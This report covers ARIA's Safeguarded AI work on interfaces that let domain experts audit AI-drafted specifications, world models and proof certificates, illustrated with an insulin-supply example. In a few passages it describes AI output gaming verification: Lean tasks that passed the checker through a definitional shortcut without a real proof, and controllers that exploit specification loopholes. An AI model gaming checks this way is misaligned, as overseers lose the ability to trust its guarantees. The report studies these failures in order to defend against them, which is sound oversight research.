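# Human-computer interfaces for auditing AI-generated world models and specifications

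## What TA1.3 asks for and why people must do the checking

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that funds speculative research. The programme aims to get AI systems to produce software, control systems and scientific models with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Technical Area 1.3 (TA1.3) focuses on the planners, engineers and others who must decide whether a guarantee written largely by AI means what it appears to mean. Many of them will not be mathematicians. ARIA called the area "Human-computer interface" in 2024 and "Interaction Paradigms" in 2026.

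ARIA has funded early work on drug supply, among other settings. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Suppose that an AI decides each morning how much insulin goes from which depot to which hospital, and that it comes with a proof that the chance of any hospital running out in the next 30 days is below 1 in 10,000. A supply-chain planner has to approve the AI. What does the planner still have to read?

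People must check the statement that the proof establishes and the description of depots, lorries and hospitals in which that statement holds. They don't need to check the proof, which may be enormous, because a small program can do that, and they don't need to inspect the inside of the AI. If the description assumes that refrigerated lorries never break down, or if "runs out" is defined so that expired vials count as stock, a hospital can be left without usable insulin even though the proof is valid.

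### Three artefacts and a gatekeeper

The programme's founding document is *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a thesis by David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director. It distinguishes three kinds of formal artefact.

A world model is a mathematical description of the states a real system can be in and of how those states change. A model of insulin supply would cover stock levels, journey times and demand. Dalrymple wants the model to represent two kinds of uncertainty. In some cases the odds are known, such as a lorry being late one day in twenty. In others, such as a port strike, nobody can give reliable odds, so the model leaves a range of possibilities open and the proof has to cover all of them.

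A specification is a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. In the insulin case, doing nothing could mean delivering nothing. Almost every patient who suffers from a shortage would then have suffered anyway, so a controller that never sent a vial could pass. Dalrymple offers the formula as an illustration, not as a rule for supply chains, but auditors have to notice flaws of this kind.

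A certificate is evidence, checkable by a simple program, that a system meets its specification within a given world model. Certificates are useful because a proof can be easy to check even when it was hard to find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written code, and concludes that people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the system. The revised *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) widens the definition of a certificate to include records of a randomised calculation that provably approaches the right answer the longer it runs. Anyone who receives this kind of certificate needs to know that its upper limit on harm may be an estimate.

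Dalrymple calls the whole arrangement the gatekeeper. It begins with copies of a large pre-trained AI model, each adapted to a different job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with stakeholders and proposes changes, or "patches", to the specification. Other copies propose patches to the world model, drawing on conversations with scientists, published papers or raw data. The patches go into a version control system, which records every change, and people review them there. Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow includes "human auditing and code review of all patches".

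After the specification and world model have been reviewed, developers train the AI that will do the actual work, using methods that make it easier to verify. Another AI searches for a certificate that this system stays within its limits under every starting condition the world model allows. The system goes into use only if a formally verified proof checker accepts the certificate.

Dalrymple wanted the AI that drafts models and specifications to have roughly human ability, while the AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable. This difference is reasonable because a person has to understand the models, whereas a machine checks the proofs.

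### The root of trust

Dalrymple's case for human auditing comes down to four steps:

1. A proof about a program's inputs and outputs cannot establish that nobody gets hurt. Physical safety can be proved only relative to a mathematical model of the surroundings.
2. The proof takes that model as given. The model is therefore the "root of trust", and an error in it can undo the guarantee however sound the logic.
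3. So teams of people must audit the model.
4. So people must be able to read the language of the model, and formal tools must be able to work with it.

This argument is hard to dispute as far as the root of trust. The step from "the model must be right" to "people must audit it" is weaker, because there are other ways to gain confidence in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank several. An opaque simulator learned from data is near the bottom. Above it are machine-generated models that testers compare with models from the scientific literature, then models "fully audited by human domain experts", and then models proved to follow from the laws of physics. They admit that the physics route would require immense computation, and that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Deriving the behaviour of hospital pharmacists from particle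 physics is impractical, so for drug deliveries the realistic options are human audit and testing against data.

Data can expose a wrong journey time but not a specification that treats expired vials as stock, because that is a mistake about what people want. This seems the better argument for human checking, and it applies more to specifications than to world models. It also gets stronger as AI improves. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure.

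Step 4 has its own difficulty because, as the same authors concede, a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate may not exist. Their solution is to list a set of things that people might do, without predicting which they will do, and require the proof to hold for each. This keeps the model readable, but presumably makes the guarantee looser or the proof harder.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and added that run-time monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring is wrong because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it still is. Whether anyone will specify and verify such properties is an open empirical question, and the answer depends partly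 on whether people can do the reading that the plan assigns to them.

### What ARIA asked for in 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 thesis Dalrymple wanted TA1.3 to build a "professional-grade user experience" for a long list of tasks:

- drawing formal, explainable goals out of stakeholders
- auditing and editing scientific models
- working interactively with AI modelling assistants
- reviewing proven guarantees and sample trajectories, meaning example runs of the modelled system
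- red-teaming, or deliberately hunting for failures
- writing new safety specifications when the old ones fall short
- checking at run time whether incoming data still fits the model

The list was also to include anything else in the programme that turned out to need a human interface. Success was to be measured by reviews from users across all areas of the programme.

A year later, in February 2025, ARIA published a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). Its use cases are close to Dalrymple's, though it specifies that the interfaces should improve domain experts' ability to audit, review and edit models. Its main addition was a plan for how teams would work. They would first build a toolkit, for instance a component for moving string diagrams by hand (diagrams in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them), and then go through quick rounds of prototypes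 and demonstrations. Over 30 months they were to identify every high-impact use for an interface in the programme, refine designs with the people concerned, and deliver the results.

ARIA also set a go/no-go decision after the first 12 months. To continue, a team had to show that it could "identify, scope, design, and test a small set" of interfaces for the programme. Teams that passed would build the remaining interfaces. ARIA could redirect a project or close it if it saw no viable way forward.

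These criteria are sensible for a software contractor but weak as a test of auditing. The reviewers were to be "Creators", ARIA's word for the teams it funds, who would judge relevance, usefulness and performance. The published criteria contain no target for how many errors a user should catch, so a planner could enjoy using an interface, rate it highly and still miss the expired vials.

### The change of course

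The 2024 plan had a separate machine-learning arm, which was to adapt AI models to the programme's modelling language and train systems that could be verified. ARIA intended to give all of this work to one organisation through a single £18 million grant, with applications due on 1 October 2025, but it never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to buy would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had told colleagues that they would more likely than not select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer responded by suggesting that they stop the process immediately.

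The £18 million went to tooling, the group of technical areas that includes TA1.3. Dalrymple now described the toolkit as serving "mathematical assurance and auditability" well beyond the control of physical systems, in software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Dalrymple also gave a new reason for building the tools, which was that AI would soon carry out long research projects by itself and people would need a way to oversee them.

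ARIA then dropped its planned second round of physical-world applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, became director. ARIA said at the time that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which keeps the old title, restates the case for human checking. Ammann argues that as AI proves more, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything a guarantee depends on that the proof itself does not establish. When machines do the proving and the checking, people no longer have to take the intermediate reasoning on faith, and the remaining errors are most likely to be in the statement of the problem.

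Ammann asked for six capabilities: authoring, elicitation, auditing, scalable oversight, iteration and run-time monitoring. Iteration means workflows for revising models, specifications and guarantees as a team learns more. Most of the six have a counterpart in the 2024 list. Scalable oversight is the main addition, and it comes with a new goal that a few people should be able to direct and audit the output of many more AI agents, and have good reason to rely on it.

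People are still responsible for whatever the proof assumes, including in cybersecurity, where the world model is largely replaced by a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. But the 2024 workflow had people reviewing every patch. Ammann observes that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and wants the interface to show people the decisions they need to make and direct their attention to where it matters most. Nobody can read everything at that rate, so the change was probably unavoidable. But if software chooses which assumptions a person sees, a bad choice can hide the one that is wrong, so the software that chooses also becomes part of the trust base.

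The plan for producing drafts has also changed. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, says the new thesis moves away from dedicated machine learning for world models. Vilkinsons heads HASH, the company that leads TA1.3 and is continuing that research itself. For the rest of the programme, the drafts will presumably come from whatever frontier models are available, rather than from versions limited to roughly human ability. Ammann lists how much such models can help as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

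### Auditing and its neighbours

These activities overlap in practice, but the insulin case helps to separate them. Elicitation draws out what people know or want before anyone has written it formally. For example, the planner knows that hospitals over-order before bank holidays but has never written it down. Authoring turns such knowledge into a formal model, with an AI doing much of the writing. Auditing checks whether an existing model or specification captures what it should. Ammann wants tools for this that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The planner supplies knowledge during elicitation and judges the model or specification during an audit, though a good counterexample will often remind the planner of a fact that the earlier conversation missed.

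Scalable oversight concerns a process rather than a document. If, overnight, one of several hundred agents shortens the assumed customs delay from three days to two, someone needs to be able to notice that the change deserves a look, then find out which agent made it and on what evidence.

An audit can reveal that the formula limits the risk per month when everyone had assumed per year, but it cannot settle whether 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable risk, or whether a rural hospital may bear more of it than a city one. Those questions belong to TA1.4, the programme's sociotechnical area. In its call for that work, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked for ways for groups with conflicting interests to deliberate over specifications and risk thresholds, and for bargaining methods to use where they cannot agree. It also asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen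 against the number of people they kill.

Dalrymple also asked TA1.4 to design how groups of stakeholders would use TA1.3's interfaces to make the final decision to deploy a system. The planner who approves the insulin model may therefore not be the person who decides to switch on the controller.

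## Can people tell whether a formal specification is right?

Dalrymple's example specification takes up two lines. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the first version of the founding document, it looks like this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\; \mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \mathrm{AIController})(\omega)\big)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \mathrm{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

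The symbols mean the following:

- $\omega\sim\Omega$ is one random draw of everything the model leaves to chance. In the insulin case, a single draw settles which lorries break down and how much insulin each patient needs.
- $S$ marks the place in the world model where a controller goes. $S\mapsto \mathrm{AIController}$ puts the AI there, and $S\mapsto \mathrm{DoNothing}$ puts in a controller that never acts.
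- $\mathrm{WorldModel}(\ldots)(\omega)$ is the history that follows from that controller and that draw.
- $\mathrm{Harmed}(v)$ is true or false for a person $v$ in a given history. Its definition sits elsewhere, and an auditor has to read that too.
- $\exists v{:}V$ means "there is at least one person $v$ in $V$", where $V$ is everyone who counts.
- $\wedge\,\neg$ means "and not".
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws. The statement in the brackets is worth 1 when true and 0 when false, so its average is the probability that it is true.

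The model runs each random draw twice, once with each controller, and the formula counts the draws in which at least one person is harmed with the AI but not without it.

Suppose the AI serves 1,000 patients and exposes each of them to an independent one-in-a-million risk of this kind. A planner who takes the limit of 1 in 10,000 to apply to each patient will approve, because one in a million is a hundred times below it. But $\exists v$ is inside the average, so the limit applies to the chance that anybody at all comes to harm:

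$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.0009995$$

That is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. With the same risk per patient, the controller would pass if it served 100 people and fail if it served 101. Limiting the risk to each person would only require adding "for every $v$" in front of the average.

Now suppose the risks are not independent. There is a one-in-a-million chance of a contaminated batch, which would poison all 1,000 patients together. The expected number of victims is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one person is harmed is now only one in a million, so the controller passes easily. The formula limits how often harm happens but not how many people are harmed at once, which a planner who worries mostly about large accidents could easily miss.

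The other trap is in the second half of the formula. A patient might have had a mild crisis without the AI but fall into a coma with it. $\mathrm{Harmed}$ is true in both histories, so the formula doesn't count this patient, even though the AI made things much worse. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple points readers to work by Halpern and colleagues on quantifying harm, and adds regret calculations to the operations a specification language would need. Using degrees of harm could fix the formula, but someone would have to decide how much worse a coma is than a mild crisis, and the auditor would have more to read.

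### Where proved systems go wrong

Software with machine-checked proofs has failed because its specifications or assumptions were wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code that connects a system to its surroundings. The team found none in the proved protocols, despite looking for more than eight months.

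A specification can guarantee too much as well as too little, as MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out. One example in the notes is whether a system guarantees that each request takes effect at most once. If an insulin order could take effect twice, one hospital might get a double delivery and another might get nothing.

Mathematics now offers a much larger sample than these three research systems, because mathematicians and AI models have been writing thousands of theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project collects open problems as Lean statements. It held 3,604 of them on 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for statements that did not express the intended mathematics, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).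 That is about one fix for every seven statements, though one fix may cover several statements and some statements may have needed several fixes.

Many of the errors are tiny. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the project's own paper, lists missing brackets, wrong quantifiers and forgotten assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) adds statements that omit part of a problem, and statements whose assumptions contradict each other, so that the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Subtraction is a particularly bad case because 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. If a modeller counted vials with natural numbers, a hospital with three vials and five patients would have a balance of zero, and the rule "the balance must never fall below zero" would always hold.

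*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) describes one such error in a Lean version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The problem concerns arithmetic modulo a number $v$, as on a clock with $v$ hours, and the Lean statement accidentally allowed $v = 0$. ChatGPT wrote the whole Lean proof while the human authors carefully checked the statement, which is the division of labour that the gatekeeper plan assumes.

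Experts make these mistakes even when they try hard to avoid them. For the *Annals* dataset, people wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed them. They then ran three rounds of AI audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which found errors in the formal versions of 11 papers (22%). In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

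People can also catch errors that AI misses. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistical learning theory with AI help, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The AI kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever more drastic rewrites. A person found the real problem by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement when a proof keeps failing. The *Annals* audit used newer models, so AI reviewers may have improved relative to people since then, but using both seems sensible.

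Proofs that AI finds on its own bring more of this work. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science with Lean proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) compares the 20.6 megabytes of proof, which a machine checks, with the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people have to read, a ratio of 379 to 1. This greatly reduces the reading, but the statements still fill roughly 30 pages of dense notation. They include 218 definitions written for these results rather than taken from Lean's community-reviewed library. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI's model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated them into Lean. Somebody still has to compare the Lean statements with the published claims.

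Custom definitions deserve the most suspicion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed Lean's check without a real proof, because of a shortcut in a definition. A system that searches hard for a certificate will tend to find any such shortcuts.

### Experiments with human readers

Much of the direct evidence on human readers concerns temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic so that a formula can describe behaviour over time. Robotics researchers use it to state what a machine may do.

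Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. They asked students in a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Formula to English, wrong | English to formula, wrong |
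|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which favors a plan in which AI writes and people read. But if a researcher misreads 15% of formulas and the errors are independent, the chance of reading ten in a row correctly is only about 20%. "Until" caused many errors. In this logic, "ration insulin until the delivery arrives" also asserts that the delivery will arrive, and about half of the 2021 students missed that.

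Auditing is harder than translation because the auditor must decide whether everything a specification permits is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 maps from a game of capture the flag, each with rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can handle measured quantities and time windows. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether some permitted plan would lose or no plan could obey the rules.

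Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The errors also tended to be the dangerous kind. When a specification allowed the player to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also compared raw formulas with English text and decision trees. People tended to prefer the English, but it did not measurably improve their accuracy.

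The follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better when they work through examples. The 55 participants were given ten specifications each, with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group just read the rules. A second had to draw routes that obeyed the rules before answering, and a third did the same with software that rejected any route that broke a rule. Excluding eight people who gave up, the groups scored 62%, 66% and 67% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took.

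The exercise may explain part of the disappointing result. To call a specification valid, participants had to draw three winning routes, but a specification that allows three winning routes may also allow a losing one. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs train them to find loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

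The earlier experiment offered three answers, so the change from 45% accuracy to 65% in the follow-up is not a real increase. Both experiments came from the same laboratory and Siu worked on both, so the follow-up is not an independent replication.

Unlike these participants, a supply-chain planner would know the subject, could take days over the job and would have colleagues to ask. But the formulas in the two experiments contained only 17 to 97 symbols, the opponents never moved, and the experimenters told everyone exactly what counted as winning. An insulin model would be far larger and its goals much vaguer. Siu and colleagues decline to predict how people would perform on real systems.

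Knowing the subject can also mislead people. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues in which trained computer scientists reasoned less strictly when a formal specification mentioned real things, because they relied on what they knew about those things. A planner who sees a variable called "stock" may well read it as "usable stock". The *Annals* project probably resembles a real audit more than the flag game does, since its reviewers presumably knew the subject and the language and wanted to get it right. Its results suggest that experts do much better than non-experts, but that careful reading still leaves too many errors for a safety case.

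### Paraphrases, examples and counterexamples

An AI could help by translating the formula into plain English, perhaps with another AI translating the English back into a formula to check whether the two match. This should catch some slips, such as a dropped condition. But English is often ambiguous where the formula is precise. For example, "The risk of harm to patients is below 1 in 10,000" could naturally describe either the limit on each person's risk or the limit on the risk that anyone is harmed. The second AI might happen to pick the formula's meaning, so the two formulas would match and the planner wouldn't notice the ambiguity. Few English summaries would mention that $v$ might be zero.

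Asking about particular cases avoids some of this. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named for the task of automatically turning what people informally want into specifications that software can check, from a handful of tests to a complete formal description. Lahiri argues that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", so the best a tool can do is ask the user well-chosen questions.

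TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, does this for computer programs. If a user requests a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder generates several candidates and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. The user then decides, for instance, whether the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If not, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and the work felt less demanding.

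This is a much bigger gain than Hurley and colleagues found, most likely because TiCoder's users did not have to find the revealing case themselves and only had to say whether the result was what they wanted. The comparison is loose, since developers were judging small programs, but it fits the insulin case well. Few planners could spot the flaw in a formal definition of a shortage, but almost any of them could say whether a hospital with eight expired vials and five patients has run out.

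But the method works only when the candidates disagree. If they all count expired vials as stock, TiCoder has no basis for generating a question about it. Candidates from the same AI model may well share a misunderstanding.

Another approach is to test which outputs a specification accepts. Lahiri describes two measures, both based on examples of inputs with correct outputs. A specification is "sound" if it accepts all the correct outputs, and "complete" to the extent that it rejects deliberately corrupted ones. For example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements shared by two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every item in the result to be in both lists and allowed no duplicates. For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], it accepts the correct output, [2,3]. Of three corrupted outputs, it rejects [2,3,5] but accepts [2] and the empty list. Requiring an item to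 be in the result if and only if it is in both lists fixes the problem.

The empty list is the same kind of loophole as the AI controller that never sends insulin. Automated checks found it, along with three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human reviewers had missed. This method works well only if the spoiled outputs resemble mistakes that people and AI models actually make.

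Tools can do something similar for temporal logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which concerns dangerous driving situations, describes STL Debugger, a program that generates behaviours fitting a formula and plots or animates them. The researchers found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment. Hurley and colleagues likewise recommend showing people edge cases automatically.

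Generated examples and counterexamples can contain only what the model contains, so they can't show problems involving anything it omits. If a model of a hospital has no expiry dates, no search will produce a case with expired vials. A person has to raise the question of expiry.

### Questions from an AI interviewer

An AI could interview the planner before writing anything. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The professionals gave the colleague broad aims and the AI rigid, detailed steps, because they did not trust the AI to work out what they meant. They wanted an AI that would question unclear goals before starting, then show them a rough draft and do a test run. The participants were early adopters describing what they wanted, so the study does not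 show whether such conversations produce better specifications.

Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, tried to measure this with SpecBench, a benchmark of 50 software projects and 48 simulated users with different tastes and levels of experience. For each project, a simulated user chooses answers to 80 design questions. An AI agent gets a short request and a record of the user's past conversations, asks a limited number of multiple-choice questions, and then predicts the 80 answers. In a separate task, the agent drafts a specification in ordinary prose, which other AI models grade.

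The agents were poor interviewers. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, stopped early and misjudged many preferences. Claude Code and Cursor CLI tended to use all their questions, but the extra questions helped little and sometimes made the specification worse. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, attributes this to the lack of a strategy for deciding which ambiguities matter most. Newer models may well do better. SpecBench uses simulated users, so it cannot show how a real planner would respond when tired from answering many questions.

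Wang and colleagues built their own agent, Buddy, which asks fewer questions and scored higher than the other agents. It creates three simulated versions of the user and asks them about each design choice. If they confidently agree, Buddy adopts their answer without asking the real user. This saves time, but if all three are wrong in the same way, the user never gets a chance to object.

Any interviewer, including HASH's elicitation tool Brunch, has to decide which subjects to raise. Buddy considers only choices that relate to something in the user's original proposal, which keeps the conversation short. It would therefore never ask about expiry dates if a planner did not mention them. Asking the planner to describe the last few shortages and their causes would take longer, but it might bring up expired vials.

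## Checking a world model and the proof that rests on it

Even a perfect specification is of little use if the world model is wrong. Suppose a hospital starts with 110 packs of a drug and uses 10 a day. When its stock falls to 40, a controller orders 100 more, and in the model every order takes three days to arrive. The specification is that the hospital must never run out.

The proof takes a few lines. If $d$ is the number of days since the controller placed an order, the stock while the hospital waits is

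$$40-10d \quad\text{for}\quad 0\le d\le 3,$$

so it never falls below 10. The delivery then brings it back to 110. When no order is outstanding, the stock is above 40. Every state the model can reach is one of these two cases, so the hospital never runs out.

Now suppose customs holds one delivery for five extra days. The hospital uses its last pack at the end of day 4 and gets nothing until the end of day 8, which leaves it 40 packs short. The proof is still valid, because it covers only deliveries that take three days, but the guarantee was false.

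Running the model a million times would not reveal the problem, since the delivery would arrive on day 3 every time. The missing fact has to come from outside the model, whether from someone who has dealt with customs, from past records, or from live data once the controller is in use. Past records may not contain it. This hospital gets about 36 deliveries a year, so if customs holds one in 50, a year of records has only a 52% chance of including a hold. If the supplier has just moved production abroad, the old records may include none at all, but an experienced planner would probably anticipate the problem.

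### Drawing the model as a Petri net

One way to help the planner is to draw the model. A Petri net is a diagram of how things move through a process. It has places, usually drawn as circles, which hold tokens, and transitions, drawn as boxes, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. If each token is a pack of the drug, the hospital's net has places called "on the way", "on the shelf" and "used", and three transitions:

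- "Order" puts 100 tokens in "on the way" when the shelf is down to 40.
- "Deliver" moves those tokens to "on the shelf" three days later.
- "Dispense" moves 10 tokens a day from "on the shelf" to "used".

Basic Petri nets have no clock and cannot test whether a place is running low, so modellers add delays and conditions like these as extensions. To include the hold, they would add a place called "held at customs" and a second route to the shelf that passes through it and takes eight days.

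The original drawing omits customs, just as the equations do. But it divides the model into a few arrows, which a planner can follow, asking at each point what else might happen to the packs. Someone who has waited for a customs release may well object that the single arrow from the lorry to the shelf leaves out that step.

For larger models, experts could review one part each. The Topos Institute, which applies category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together), has built tools for this. Its *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) describes ModelCollab, in which teams assemble large disease models from small, reusable diagrams of stocks and flows. In the drug example, a customs broker could check the customs net without reading the hospital's, and other hospitals could reuse the customs net. Somebody also has to review the joins between parts, because a step may be missing from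 all of them. If the supplier's net ends at the port and the hospital's begins when the lorry reaches the door, both may be accurate, but neither includes the customs hold.

CatColab, another of the institute's tools, supports many kinds of model. In May 2025, Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described it as an early alpha with several modelling languages and real-time collaborative editing. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), a release announcement, presents Petri nets as a new feature. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab* page, the aim is for anyone "from citizen to scientist" to contribute in a form they find comfortable, whether plain prose, a flowchart or differential equations. The software is meant to combine these contributions as automatically as it safely can.

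Ammann's 2026 thesis takes a similar approach. Petri nets, string diagrams and electronic circuits are all collections of objects related by rules, so Ammann hopes that one underlying system can represent them all. The planner's diagram and the prover's equations would then be views of the same model, which would help an auditor because a separate drawing can easily go out of date.

Experiments with a different tool suggest that diagrams can help people find errors. Alloy generates examples that fit a specification and draws them as generic graphs of dots and arrows. One student quoted in Prasad, Greenman and colleagues' *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) called such graphs "essentially useless for more than 10 or so atoms" (individual objects). The same researchers built Cope and Drag, which lets users add a few layout rules, such as keeping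 related objects together.

*Lightweight Diagramming for Lightweight Formal Methods* (2025) compares its new diagrams with generic graphs in a test on 40 people with programming skills. Each participant judged a noughts-and-crosses board and a face, one drawn with the new diagrams and the other with the generic graphs. For each, they saw a correct example and then a faulty one. The faulty board did not form a grid, and the faulty face had an eyebrow level with the eyes. Of those who gave a definite answer, 71% spotted the fault and explained it correctly with the new diagrams, against 43% with the generic graphs. If unsure answers count as misses, the figures are 63% and 40%. That is a useful gain, but over a third of people using the new diagrams still missed the fault, even though the objects were familiar.

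A carefully designed picture can also hide an error. In a standard computer science puzzle, five philosophers share five forks. When a faulty specification produced a sixth fork, an expert's custom picture showed only five. Cope and Drag showed all six, because it rearranges the generic graph without dropping anything, and it reports an error if an example cannot fit the layout rules. A supply-chain picture that draws one lorry per hospital would likewise hide a duplicate order. An auditor should therefore prefer a plain diagram of the whole model to an attractive one that leaves things out.

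### Monitoring the assumptions

If the planner misses the customs hold, run-time monitoring may still detect it after the controller goes into use. The monitoring software compares incoming data with the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a January 2025 post by Ammann, proposes switching to a more cautious backup controller when the data and the model disagree.

In the hospital, the monitor could check that every order arrives within three days. It would raise an alarm on day 3, when only 10 packs are left. If an emergency supplier needs two days, the hospital would still have no packs for a day, so the alarm would be correct but too late to prevent the guarantee from failing.

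Ammann describes a design meant to prevent this, called the black-box simplex architecture. The main controller may act only while the system stays in a state from which the backup could still rescue it, so the proof has to cover only the next couple of steps. This is much easier than proving safety over months, but it still relies on a model. On day 2 the hospital has 20 packs, just enough to last until an emergency delivery. The model predicts that the normal delivery will come tomorrow, so the check passes. The delivery doesn't come, and the remaining packs are too few to last until an emergency delivery.

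The hospital can avoid this by ordering slightly earlier:

| Policy | Reorder at | Result of a five-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 packs | 4 days without stock |
| Original, with monitor and emergency supplier | 40 packs | 1 day without stock |
| Earlier order, with monitor and emergency supplier | 50 packs | No shortage |
| Enough stock to wait out the hold | 80 packs | No shortage |

With monitoring, 10 extra packs are as effective as 40 without it. Monitoring is therefore well worth having, provided that the emergency delivery isn't held up at the same customs office as the regular one.

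Monitors are slower to detect a wrong probability. Suppose the model assumes that one lorry in twenty is late, but the true rate has risen to one in ten. The hospital should then expect between three and four late deliveries a year instead of about two. But even at the old rate, about one year in ten would have four or more, so a year of data could easily fail to show whether the rate had changed. And if a contaminated batch arrives, the monitor may detect nothing unusual until a ward full of patients is already sick. Monitoring works best for assumptions whose failure can be seen early enough to act on.

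### Reading a certificate

The planner can rely on a checker to verify the proof, but still has to read the theorem: "If the hospital starts with 110 packs and uses 10 a day, and every order of 100 packs takes three days, its stock never falls below 10." Each condition in the "if" clause is an assumption that the planner needs to compare with the real hospital.

Some assumptions deserve more attention than others. The formula $40-10d$ reaches zero at $d=4$, so a delivery one day later than the assumed three would use up the whole margin. An interface could calculate how far each assumption can change before the proof fails, and list the most fragile first. The planner would then see the three-day delivery assumption near the top without having to read the proof.

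The planner also needs to know which controller, hospital and period the theorem covers. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Checking every wire and transistor might be impossible in practice. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, which can reveal whether anyone has changed the software since the proof. Ammann acknowledges that the buyer still has to trust the hardware.

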